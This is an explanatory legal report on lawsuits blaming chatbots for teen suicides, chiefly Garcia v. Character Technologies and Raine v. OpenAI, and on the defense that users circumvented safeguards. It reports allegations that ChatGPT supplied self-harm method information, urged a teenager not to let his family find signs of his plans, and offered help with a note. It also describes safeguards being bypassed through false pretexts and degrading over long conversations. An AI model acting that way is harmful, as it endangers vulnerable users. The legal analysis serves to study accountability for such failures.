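# Chatbot harm lawsuits and the defense that users circumvented safeguards

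## What do these lawsuits claim, and what is a misuse defense?

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI* are the two leading American lawsuits by parents seeking to hold an AI chatbot's maker liable for a child's death. Megan Garcia sued in the federal district court for the Middle District of Florida in October 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversation with role-playing characters on the app Character.AI. She named the app's maker, its two founders and Google as defendants. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, on August 26, 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of using ChatGPT. They named ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, two related companies and OpenAI's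 chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants.

The user's conduct plays a different role in each case. In Garcia, Judge Anne Conway's May 2025 ruling depended on whether a chatbot's output is speech and whether the app is a product. In Raine, OpenAI attributed the harm "in whole or in part" to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, as NBC News reported in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. This is a misuse defense, the argument that a maker is not liable, or is less liable, because the harm came from improper use of the product.

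### The claims

Suppose a company trains its general-purpose chatbot not to give teenagers extreme weight-loss plans. A 16-year-old wrestler who wants to drop a weight class gets one anyway and follows it. He ends up in the hospital, and his parents sue the company.

Their first claim would probably be strict product liability, meaning liability for harm caused by a defective product, without proof that the maker was careless. They would allege a design defect, which is a flaw in the product's design rather than an error in making one unit. California has two tests for design defects, and the Raines plead both in their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025). Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The wrestler's parents would argue that nobody expects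 an everyday assistant to give a child a dangerous diet.

Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Much of the dispute is then about whether a safer design was feasible. The wrestler's parents might propose that the chatbot end any such conversation with a minor. The Raines make a similar argument. They allege that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted material outright, so OpenAI could have built an equally firm stop for conversations about self-harm. This test gives a company more ways to defend itself, since it can argue that such a stop would also turn away people with good reasons to ask, or people whom a continued conversation might help.

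Both tests assume that a chatbot is a product, which is disputed. Ayanian points out in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically viewed software as a service. Conway let Garcia's product claims proceed only to the extent that they arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas expressed in it. In *USA Trends and Developments*, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) see a wider move in this direction, with courts now focusing less on whether software in general is a product and more on whether a particular feature resembles something product law already covers, such as a warning, a default setting or a safety mechanism.

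A failure-to-warn claim concerns what the maker told people about the product rather than how it was designed. According to the Raines, California law requires a maker to warn of dangers that it knew of, or could have known of given the science of the time. The wrestler's parents would argue that the company should have told them its chatbot's refusals sometimes fail. They would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. Florida law is similar on this point. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that a plaintiff who never read the label, or who already knew the risk, cannot show that the failure to warn caused the harm. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known its dangers, and the allegation was enough at that stage of the case.

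A negligence claim concerns the maker's conduct, so the plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty of reasonable care, breached it, and caused the harm by doing so. For the wrestler, the evidence might be that the company skipped tests with teenage users before launch. On causation, California courts ask whether the wrongful act was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and Ayanian expects the answer in chatbot cases to depend heavily on the facts. Later suits make the same set of claims. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes design-defect, warning and negligence claims in a suit against OpenAI filed that November by the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old ChatGPT user.

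Plaintiffs address the user's conduct in these claims before any company has answered them. In all four of their design and warning counts, the Raines allege that Adam was using ChatGPT in a "reasonably foreseeable manner". They also fault OpenAI for not warning families how easily users could get around its safety features. So a company that argues in such a case that the user circumvented its safeguards may support the plaintiffs' warning claim.

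### The defenses

Say the wrestler told the chatbot that he was a 30-year-old coach. The company would call this misuse. The strength of that defense depends mostly on whether the misuse was foreseeable, meaning that the company should reasonably have expected it and therefore had to design or warn against it. Teenagers lying about their age is plausibly foreseeable misuse. The defense can end the case if the misuse was unforeseeable and caused the injury. If the misuse was foreseeable, the claim survives, but the wrestler's lie may still reduce what his family recovers.

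That reduction comes from comparative fault, the rule that divides responsibility for a harm by percentage and cuts damages accordingly. If a jury put the wrestler's losses at $1 million and his share of the fault at 30 percent, the company would owe $700,000. Comparative fault ordinarily reduces damages without eliminating liability, although some states bar recovery once the plaintiff's share passes a threshold. OpenAI's phrase "in whole or in part" covers both an argument that would defeat the Raines' claims and one that would only reduce their damages.

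A superseding cause is a later event so unforeseeable that it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, so proving one would end the case against the company. If a rival had secretly drugged the wrestler the day before he collapsed, the company could argue that the drug, not the diet, was the legal cause of his injury. Misuse and superseding cause can overlap when the later event is something the user did, and companies often plead both. But a superseding cause doesn't have to involve the user, and misuse can happen before or during the exchange with the chatbot.

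Breach of the terms of use is a weaker argument than it may sound. The terms are a contract, and a user who breaks them may lose the account, but the duties behind a product or negligence claim come from the law, whatever the contract provides. A breach therefore does not normally end a tort case by itself. It serves mainly as evidence that the company told the user not to do something, so doing it was improper or at least partly the user's own fault. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). Minors can also generally back out of contracts, and Garcia disavowed any contract Sewell had made with Character Technologies.

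The last two defenses have little to do with how the user behaved. Section 230 is a US statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, and where it applies, it ends the claim. It is doubtful that it covers chatbots, since the wrestler's diet plan was written by the company's own model rather than by another user. Plaintiffs still prepare for it. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026), by the lawyer Gary Rinkerman, describes a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff's complaint tried to rebut a Section 230 defense before OpenAI had raised one.

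Character Technologies mainly argued that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, bars tort claims over harmful speech, even speech that allegedly led to a suicide. Accepting this argument would end claims based on what a chatbot said, even when the user had followed every rule. Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

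Misuse and comparative fault are usually affirmative defenses, grounds for avoiding liability that the defendant must raise and prove. The company, rather than the wrestler's parents, would have to prove that he misused the product or was otherwise at fault, and that his conduct contributed to the harm.

### The stages of a case

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the alleged facts and the legal claims. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at the start. California's counterpart is the demurrer. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would offer a remedy. If the wrestler's parents allege that the chatbot produced the plan and that their son followed it, the judge assumes both. In federal court, the allegations must also be plausible. At this stage, the judge ordinarily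 would not consider chat logs in which the wrestler posed as a coach unless the parents had included them in the complaint. A misuse defense is hard to win this early because it usually depends on facts that the plaintiff has left out.

A judge can dismiss some claims and let others continue. In Garcia, Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let Garcia's other claims continue. In California's coordinated social media cases, young users blame platforms for harm to their mental health. The court dismissed the product liability claims in October 2023 but kept a negligence claim against all the defendants, as it recounted in the *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct* (2024).

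Next, the defendant files an answer, which admits or denies each allegation and lists the defendant's affirmative defenses. Lawyers tend to list every defense they might later want, because leaving one out can forfeit it, so listing misuse is little evidence that the defense is strong. The two sides then exchange documents and take testimony, which is called discovery. After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. If a dispute remains, the case goes to trial. The process can take years. The judge in the social media cases refused the companies summary judgment only in November 2025, and sent three cases to trial, as Atkins reported in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (2025).

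Surviving dismissal therefore does not prove what happened. Conway allowed a claim related to Garcia's allegation that Google received access to Sewell's data, but noted that discovery might show the allegation to be untrue. Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows internet cases, warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that interim wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope about how such suits will end.

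Refusals to dismiss do affect settlement bargaining, though. A federal defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, as the free-speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and Judge Conway denied Character Technologies permission to appeal early. Ulmer and colleagues observe that even a company that eventually wins may face pressure to settle and extensive discovery into its design decisions and internal tests. The parties in Garcia announced a settlement in January 2026, according to Rinkerman, so no jury will decide whether Garcia's allegations were true.

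The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) groups Raine with other suits against OpenAI so that one judge can manage them together. There were twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and 33 by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

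### Safeguards and three kinds of circumvention

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a chatbot from producing harmful output. Some safeguards are trained into the model, so that it refuses certain requests or points users who show signs of distress toward help. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) describes training a model to respond to distress in this way. Other safeguards are separate programs that scan messages and can block them. Still others govern who uses the product and how, such as age limits and the parental controls that OpenAI announced after the Raines sued. A product can detect a danger without acting on it. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged many of Adam's messages for self-harm and that no safeguard cut the conversations off.

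Circumvention means getting output that a safeguard was meant to block, whether or not the user intended to defeat it. It covers at least three different situations.

One is a deliberate attack, in which the user knows that the safeguard exists and writes input designed to make it fail. The company's misuse defense would be strongest if the wrestler had looked for such a technique and used it. But a deliberate attack can still be foreseeable, because developers know that people attack safeguards, and many test their own models against such attacks before release.

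Another is a false pretext, where the user asks in ordinary language but gives an untrue reason, such as that the material is for a work of fiction. The wrestler's claim to be a coach is an example. He deceived the system, which counts against him. But real coaches and novelists ask such questions too, and the company chose to let an unverified statement of purpose change the answer. A pretext may also be partly true, since a troubled teenager may in fact be writing a story.

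A safeguard can also weaken by itself over a long, ordinary conversation. The wrestler talks with the chatbot about training every evening for two months. It refuses him an extreme plan in the first week but supplies one in the eighth, though he has used no tricks. The Raines offer some evidence that this happens. By their reading of a safety report that OpenAI published in August 2025, GPT-4o, the model Adam used, handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100 percent of the time in tests with a single message, but 73.5 percent in tests with several rounds of conversation. The two tests may have differed in more than length, and neither figure shows what went wrong in Adam's own chats. But the drop is large, and it is relevant to what OpenAI could have expected from a product that people use for hours.

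It seems a stretch to call that last situation misuse, since the user did only what the product's design encourages. Real chat histories are also unlikely to fit neatly into one of these situations. If the wrestler had talked with the chatbot for two months and lied about his age once, in the third week, a jury would have to decide whether the lie affected the plan he received in the eighth week.

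## What did the court decide in Garcia v. Character Technologies?

On May 21, 2025, Judge Conway let most of Megan Garcia's lawsuit go forward without considering whether Sewell had misused the app (785 F. Supp. 3d 1157). She took the facts from Garcia's amended complaint, and no court ever tested them.

### The allegations

According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's account, Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. The app offers chatbots called Characters. The company supplies some, and users create others by writing a name and a description. Sewell talked with several, including one presented as a licensed therapist, but mostly with imitations of fictional characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Garcia alleged that he became addicted within a couple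 of months. He spent more time alone, quit his school basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app, and attributed his troubles to social media.

Sewell's parents took his phone away on February 23, 2024. Five days later he found it and told a Character imitating Daenerys Targaryen that he could "come home" to her right away. The Character urged him to do so, and he died by suicide shortly afterwards. Neither he nor the Character mentioned suicide in those last messages. Goldman writes that Sewell "arguably interpreted" the Character's replies as encouragement to die, and the parties would probably have argued that question at length at trial.

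The two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left that November to start Character Technologies. Google later sold the company cloud computing, and in August 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both men. Garcia claimed that Google had helped make the app. A Google spokesperson denied this when she sued, according to CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*.

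Besides product liability and negligence, Garcia claimed wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

### The First Amendment argument

The defendants argued that Character.AI's users have a First Amendment right to receive the Characters' output. A company normally can't assert other people's rights in court, and Garcia argued that Character Technologies couldn't either. Conway disagreed, citing cases in which the Supreme Court had let a vendor challenge a ban on beer sales to young men on their behalf, and a lecturer assert the right of unmarried people to obtain contraceptives. She reasoned that Garcia's suit would restrict what Character Technologies could distribute, so the company could assert the rights of users who wanted to receive it.

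That helped the defendants only if the output was speech. They compared the Characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games and to people talking on social media, and courts have protected both. Conway wanted to know in what respect they were alike. The Supreme Court protected video games in 2011 because games communicate ideas, through dialogue and plot among other things. The defendants, she wrote, "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system that runs a chatbot.)

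Conway held that speech has to be expressive. To decide whether Character.AI's output was, she turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about how social media platforms moderate posts. Barrett wrote that if a platform's managers decide to remove posts that favor some position and write an algorithm to do it, the algorithm carries out their choice about which messages to exclude, and the First Amendment protects that choice. But she asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if the managers tell an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and leave it to determine what counts. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the work of the AI tool, at least "at this stage of the litigation".

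She was therefore "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech, which is narrower than holding that it was not speech. The defendants could have raised the point again with evidence of how people train and steer the Characters. Winning it would not necessarily have ended the case, because Garcia had argued that free-speech protection would not extend to output this harmful even if it was speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025).

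### App design and expression

The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, as OpenAI says of ChatGPT, and so was not subject to strict product liability. Florida's courts have no fixed definition of a product, and the legal treatise they follow gives only examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have mostly agreed that ideas and words are not products, and they have refused to apply product liability law to the violence in a video game. They have disagreed about whether apps are products.

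Conway relied on *Brookes v. Lyft*, a 2022 decision by a Florida trial court. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from the way the app worked, not from any idea in it. Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's allegations. The complaints about the sexual conversations and about what Characters said about suicide concerned content. But Garcia also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had Characters imitate human mannerisms. These were design choices, and Conway treated the app as a product only for claims based on them.

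The distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which, if it is a defect, is one regardless of what the Characters write. It is much harder to apply to the Characters' mannerisms, such as writing "uhm" or insisting that they are real people, because the alleged defect is in the words.

Conway joined the two halves with an argument about causation. She reasoned that the conversations may have harmed Sewell, but they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Read literally, this would turn nearly every complaint about content into a complaint about design, since a chatbot can produce only what its design permits. She probably meant it only as a reason to let the claims continue. At trial, Garcia would have had to prove that an age check or less humanlike Characters would have made a difference to her son.

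### Google, the founders and the emotional-distress claim

Conway accepted two theories of Google's liability. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if it substantially participates in integrating its component into a finished product and thereby makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, along with computing power that the app could not have run without. Alleging only that Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not have been enough.

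The other theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. Conway pointed to warnings from Google employees that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text as evidence of knowledge, and to Google's cloud services as the substantial help. In 2023 the Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter liable for terrorists' use of its platform, but that platform was open to everyone. Google provided its services only to sophisticated customers and had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs.

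Both theories relied heavily on assuming that the complaint was true. Goldman notes that Conway could not consider anything Google or Character Technologies had done to fix the problem after 2021, and such evidence might have defeated the inference that Google knew of a defect. He also worries that the component theory would expose any company that licenses a model to others to liability. That concern seems to go beyond the ruling, which relied on allegations of unusually close involvement.

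The founders objected that a Florida court had no power over them. Garcia answered that they controlled the company so completely that the law should treat them and the company as one. Conway declined, for the time being, to dismiss them and allowed 90 days to gather evidence on this question. Both men renewed the objection that August, as Mealey's *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025) reported. In December, Garcia was still opposing a founder's request to leave the case, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

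Conway dismissed only one claim outright, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts require outrageous conduct, which typically means offensive physical contact, and Sewell and the Characters had interacted only on a screen. The claim was also flawed because Garcia was suing over her own distress, but the conduct was directed at her son and she was not present for it.

### Sewell's own conduct

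Conway did not discuss misuse, comparative fault, circumvention, or Section 230 in her ruling. She also did not attribute any argument about comparative fault or circumvention to the defendants.

Conway came closest to addressing the circumvention defense in her discussion of negligence. The defendants said that they had no duty to prevent a suicide because they had never had custody of Sewell. Conway agreed that they had no custody, but found that they had a duty because, by releasing the app, they had created "a foreseeable risk of harm" that they were in a position to control. She meant a general risk to the public. Whether a company should expect a particular kind of misuse is a separate question, but her finding would have given a plaintiff a useful starting point for arguing that some misuse was foreseeable.

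The defendants made one argument about the family's behavior. They objected to the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia, Sewell's mother, had not alleged that she monitored his technology, used parental controls or routinely read warnings. Conway knew of no authority that required a plaintiff to plead such a history.

Outside court, Character.AI did attribute some of the explicit content to the user. The app lets people edit a Character's replies, and Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, told CBS News that Sewell had rewritten a number of them to make them explicit. "The most sexually graphic responses were not originated by the Character," he said. The app marks edited replies, according to Michigan Public (2024), so the claim should have been easy to check.

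Ruoti's statement, if true, would have weakened Garcia's complaints about the most graphic messages. It is less clear that editing the messages would have amounted to misuse. Ruoti said that the company had protections against sexual content, so a user who typed in what a Character would not write arguably circumvented them. But he would have done so with a feature that the company built and offered to teenagers, so it is hard to call the use unforeseeable. The statement also would not affect most of the case, because Ruoti did not say that Sewell had edited the final exchange, and the claims about the missing age check and the alleged addiction do not depend on who wrote the explicit lines.

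It is unclear whether the company ever made this argument in court. It would most naturally have done so in its answer to the complaint, which Conway ordered it to file by June 10, 2025. It could also have invoked Florida's comparative-fault rule there. Law360's chronology of the case mentions no such defense.

### The critics and the request to appeal

Most of the criticism was about speech. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that the ruling "misses the mark". Goldman argued more bluntly that stringing words together is speech, and that a court can sensibly ask only who the speaker was. He partly blamed the defendants for relying on the rights of listeners, which let them avoid saying who had produced the words but gave up the stronger argument that a company has its own right to publish. He also thought Barrett's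 concurrence, which is not binding law, was a weak basis for the decision.

In a proposed friend-of-the-court brief, FIRE (2025) argued that a chatbot's output is a joint work, because developers express themselves through how they train and adjust the model and users express themselves through what they type. This argument identifies the speakers, so it answers Barrett's question better than the defendants did. But if a user's messages make the output partly his own expression, a company can more easily argue that he shares responsibility for it.

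Goldman also called the line between design and expression "illusory", because nobody can describe what is wrong with an app without describing what it does. His objection is strong for the humanlike mannerisms but weaker for age checks. He argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks if the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. But a month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites.

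Garcia's side saw the same order as a turning point. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, Garcia's co-counsel Meetali Jain and the Center's Camille Carlton welcomed it, and Carlton called it a "tidal shift" for AI developers. Supporters and opponents both tended to overstate the ruling. The trade group NetChoice described it as a ruling that AI output has no First Amendment protection, but Conway had not held that. A trial judge's refusal to dismiss a case also does not bind other courts.

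Character Technologies asked for permission to file an immediate appeal. A federal judge can allow this when a debatable question of law controls the case and an early answer could shorten it. FIRE argued that the speech question qualified because a ruling for the company might end the suit. It added that early decisions about a new technology tend to last, citing a 1997 ruling on Section 230 that hundreds of courts later followed.

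Conway found the outside briefs unhelpful and denied all four motions to file one, according to Mealey's *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). She then refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025. She reasoned that the case would go forward even if the company won on appeal, and that the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). An early appeal is meant for questions that a court can answer without examining the facts.

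### The settlement

The parties told the court on January 7, 2026 that they had agreed to settle. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covered Character Technologies, both founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases from New York, Colorado and Texas. The parties did not disclose the terms. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the filings contain no admission of liability.

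The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete their settlement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Law360 reported that the settlement was still pending in late February, when a judge ordered a Florida law firm to document its claim to a share of the fees.

Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and she never reconsidered the speech question with evidence before her. The court also never decided whether anything Sewell did should count against his family's claim.

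Other suits against Character Technologies may not resolve these points soon, because the company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, which generally pauses litigation against a company. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if no buyer offered to keep it running. The bankruptcy court approved bidding rules on November 4, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

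## What did OpenAI argue in Raine v. OpenAI, and how does the family answer?

The dispute in Raine, unlike the Garcia ruling, centers on the user's own conduct. OpenAI answered the lawsuit on November 25, 2025, and argued among other things that Adam Raine had worked around ChatGPT's safeguards. His parents had already alleged part of this, but they see it as a fault in the product.

### The complaint

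According to the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC filed in the autumn of 2025, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late fall he was writing to it about loneliness and anxiety, and in December he mentioned suicide. The Raines allege that over the following months ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see how much danger he was in, and offered to help him write a note. He died on April 11, 2025, a few hours after a last exchange with ChatGPT about his preparations.

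The Raines blame the design of GPT-4o, which stored personal details by default, wrote as if it had feelings, flattered users and prolonged conversations. They say OpenAI chose these features to make people depend on the model. They also allege that Altman moved the launch up to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, which squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week. OpenAI responded that the model had passed thorough mental health testing. As evidence of flattery, the Raines quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". But the admission is weaker evidence because it was about an update released in late April 2025, after Adam's death.

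The family's lawyers changed their view of OpenAI's rules for the model between the two versions of the lawsuit. Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint* (2025) described those rules as "designed to prevent the very harm that killed Adam Raine". The amended version omits that phrase and treats the rules as part of the cause of his death.

From July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required the model to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, the company replaced them with its Model Spec, a public rulebook for the model's behavior. The Model Spec instructed the model to let users in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". On February 12, 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed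 content and covered it under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations.

The clearer change in the passages the Raines quote is that OpenAI now wanted the model to stay in the conversation. The Raines call this the end of a flat ban on discussing suicide, which is a broader claim than the passages support. The 2022 rule covered content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, and a teenager who writes that he is in despair is not necessarily asking for any of that. Under the February 2025 rules, the model still "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The Raines point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. That fits their theory, although a boy whose condition was getting worse might have written more under any rules.

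The family alleges that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for signs of harm, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16. Yet a photograph of his preparations, sent on the night he died, scored zero for self-harm risk.

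It is less clear what OpenAI knew at the time. The Raines say its systems tracked all this as it happened, but they presumably had no access to the company's internal records when they sued. They may have run Adam's messages through OpenAI's moderation tool afterwards. They also write that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs, which suggests nobody had done one. Discovery should show what the systems recorded and whether any employee saw it.

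### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI mainly argues that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, with misuse as a fallback argument. "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the event, the company wrote, it included Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Only "unforeseeable" is about what OpenAI could have expected, and the other four labels could all describe use the company had foreseen.

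OpenAI relied on its terms of use to argue that Adam's use was improper. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* quotes a rule that users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". The Raines do not deny that Adam got past the crisis messages, but they say he did it easily, by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions. They also say OpenAI made this possible by instructing the model to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify their intent. The rule also weakens the claim that his use was unforeseeable, since a company has little reason to forbid something it does not expect anyone to try.

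OpenAI also cited a ban on using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. A news report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes it more narrowly, as a ban on asking for advice about self-harm. Some of Adam's alleged questions would violate even the narrower ban. But if the ban covers any conversation about suicidal feelings, users break the terms by confiding in ChatGPT, even though OpenAI had instructed it to hear them out.

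OpenAI's terms also require users under 18 to have a parent's consent. The Raines answer that OpenAI did not verify ages and let minors open accounts without asking a parent, and that the product had Adam's age on file. This breach probably doesn't help OpenAI much. To connect it to his death, the company would have to argue that asking for consent might have changed what happened, and the Raines would then question why OpenAI never asked a parent.

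OpenAI also argued that it warns users against relying too heavily on ChatGPT. Under the terms, users accept that they use it "at your sole risk" and agree not to treat its output as their only source of facts, and an FAQ page tells them to check what it produces. These warnings tell users that an answer may be wrong, but the Raines mostly complain that the information was accurate enough to be dangerous and that the chatbot encouraged their son. A warning about factual errors would not have prepared a family for either. The "sole risk" clause is broader, but it is a contract term and may not bind Adam because he was a minor.

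OpenAI's best fact is probably that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times, as Carrier Management reported. The Raines accept that it repeatedly gave him a hotline number, but object that it then continued the conversation and often answered the question. By their count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, or very roughly a dozen times for each referral, though the two sides' numbers measure different things. A jury could take the referrals as proof that the safeguards worked and that Adam ignored them, or it could conclude that the system had detected the danger more than 100 times and that OpenAI had given it no stronger response.

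OpenAI also argued that Adam was at risk long before he used ChatGPT, citing his own statements that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years. The Raines can hardly dispute that he said so, because their complaint quotes a message in which he traced those thoughts back to about age 11. ChatGPT could still have been a substantial factor in his death, but the earlier risk makes it harder to prove that he would have lived if the chatbot had been safer.

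The company also blamed Adam's "failure to heed warnings" and the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". It said that in his last weeks he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The Raines reply that ChatGPT was turning him away from those people. In one exchange they quote, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave something where his family would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. If that exchange is accurate and complete, it badly damages this part of the defense. The word "obvious" does too, because Adam had described his distress to ChatGPT in more detail than he is known to have shared with anyone else.

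Finally, OpenAI argued that Section 230 bars the claims. To win on that argument, it would need to persuade the court that ChatGPT's replies count as someone else's content.

### Did Adam use ChatGPT as OpenAI designed it?

Edelson, the family's lawyer, had objected that Adam was only using ChatGPT as OpenAI designed it, and an OpenAI employee's account gives this some support. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of the company's safety team told the *New York Times* before the lawsuit that OpenAI had deliberately trained ChatGPT not to cut off users who discuss suicide, because users find that jarring. The model was supposed to keep talking and direct them to helplines.

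So the two sides seem to agree that OpenAI wanted the conversations to continue, but disagree about why. The Raines say OpenAI wanted to increase use of the product. The employee said the reason was the user's welfare, which is not an unreasonable explanation. In response, the Raines cite a September 17, 2025 open letter from a group of clinicians who wanted ChatGPT to respond to any suicidal message by immediately saying that it is not human and can't provide the support needed, and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line.

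Edelson's point is weaker for the most serious allegations. OpenAI's rules prohibited the model from enabling self-harm, so if ChatGPT helped Adam prepare, it was doing what the company had tried to prevent. And no one programmed those replies in the ordinary sense. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a model makes the choices it does. OpenAI could use this to argue that no particular design decision produced the replies. But a design can be defective even if its maker never wanted the result, and the Raines could answer that releasing such an unpredictable system to teenagers was a design decision.

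### Which kind of circumvention does the record support?

OpenAI portrays Adam's conduct as deliberate. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* summarizes the company's claim that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. That description fits a false pretext better than a deliberate attack on the software, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that he used a technical method. A false pretext is also the best-supported form of circumvention in the case, because both sides say that he gave untrue reasons for some of his questions.

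The argument that Adam used a pretext to get around the safeguards does not explain his last exchange with ChatGPT. As the Raines quote it, he stated plainly what he was preparing, without any pretext, and ChatGPT replied, "I know what you're asking". Edelson, the family's lawyer, says that OpenAI has "no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life".

A safeguard that weakened over a long conversation might be the explanation. Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can fail this way, but nobody has publicly shown that this happened in his case. The Raines allege that ChatGPT was already discussing methods in January, within weeks of his first mention of suicide, which may suggest the safeguard was weak from the start. Comparing ChatGPT's replies to similar, plainly worded messages early and late in the same conversation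 would be one way to find out.

Judging between the two accounts would take the full transcripts, and each side has so far published the excerpts that help it. OpenAI objected that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December 17 update, OpenAI said that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that it would follow the court's decision about the rest. The family apparently does not expect the wider record to hurt its case.

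### Long conversations and foreseeability

On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post called *Helping people when they need it most*. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave an example close to the Raines' allegations, in which ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

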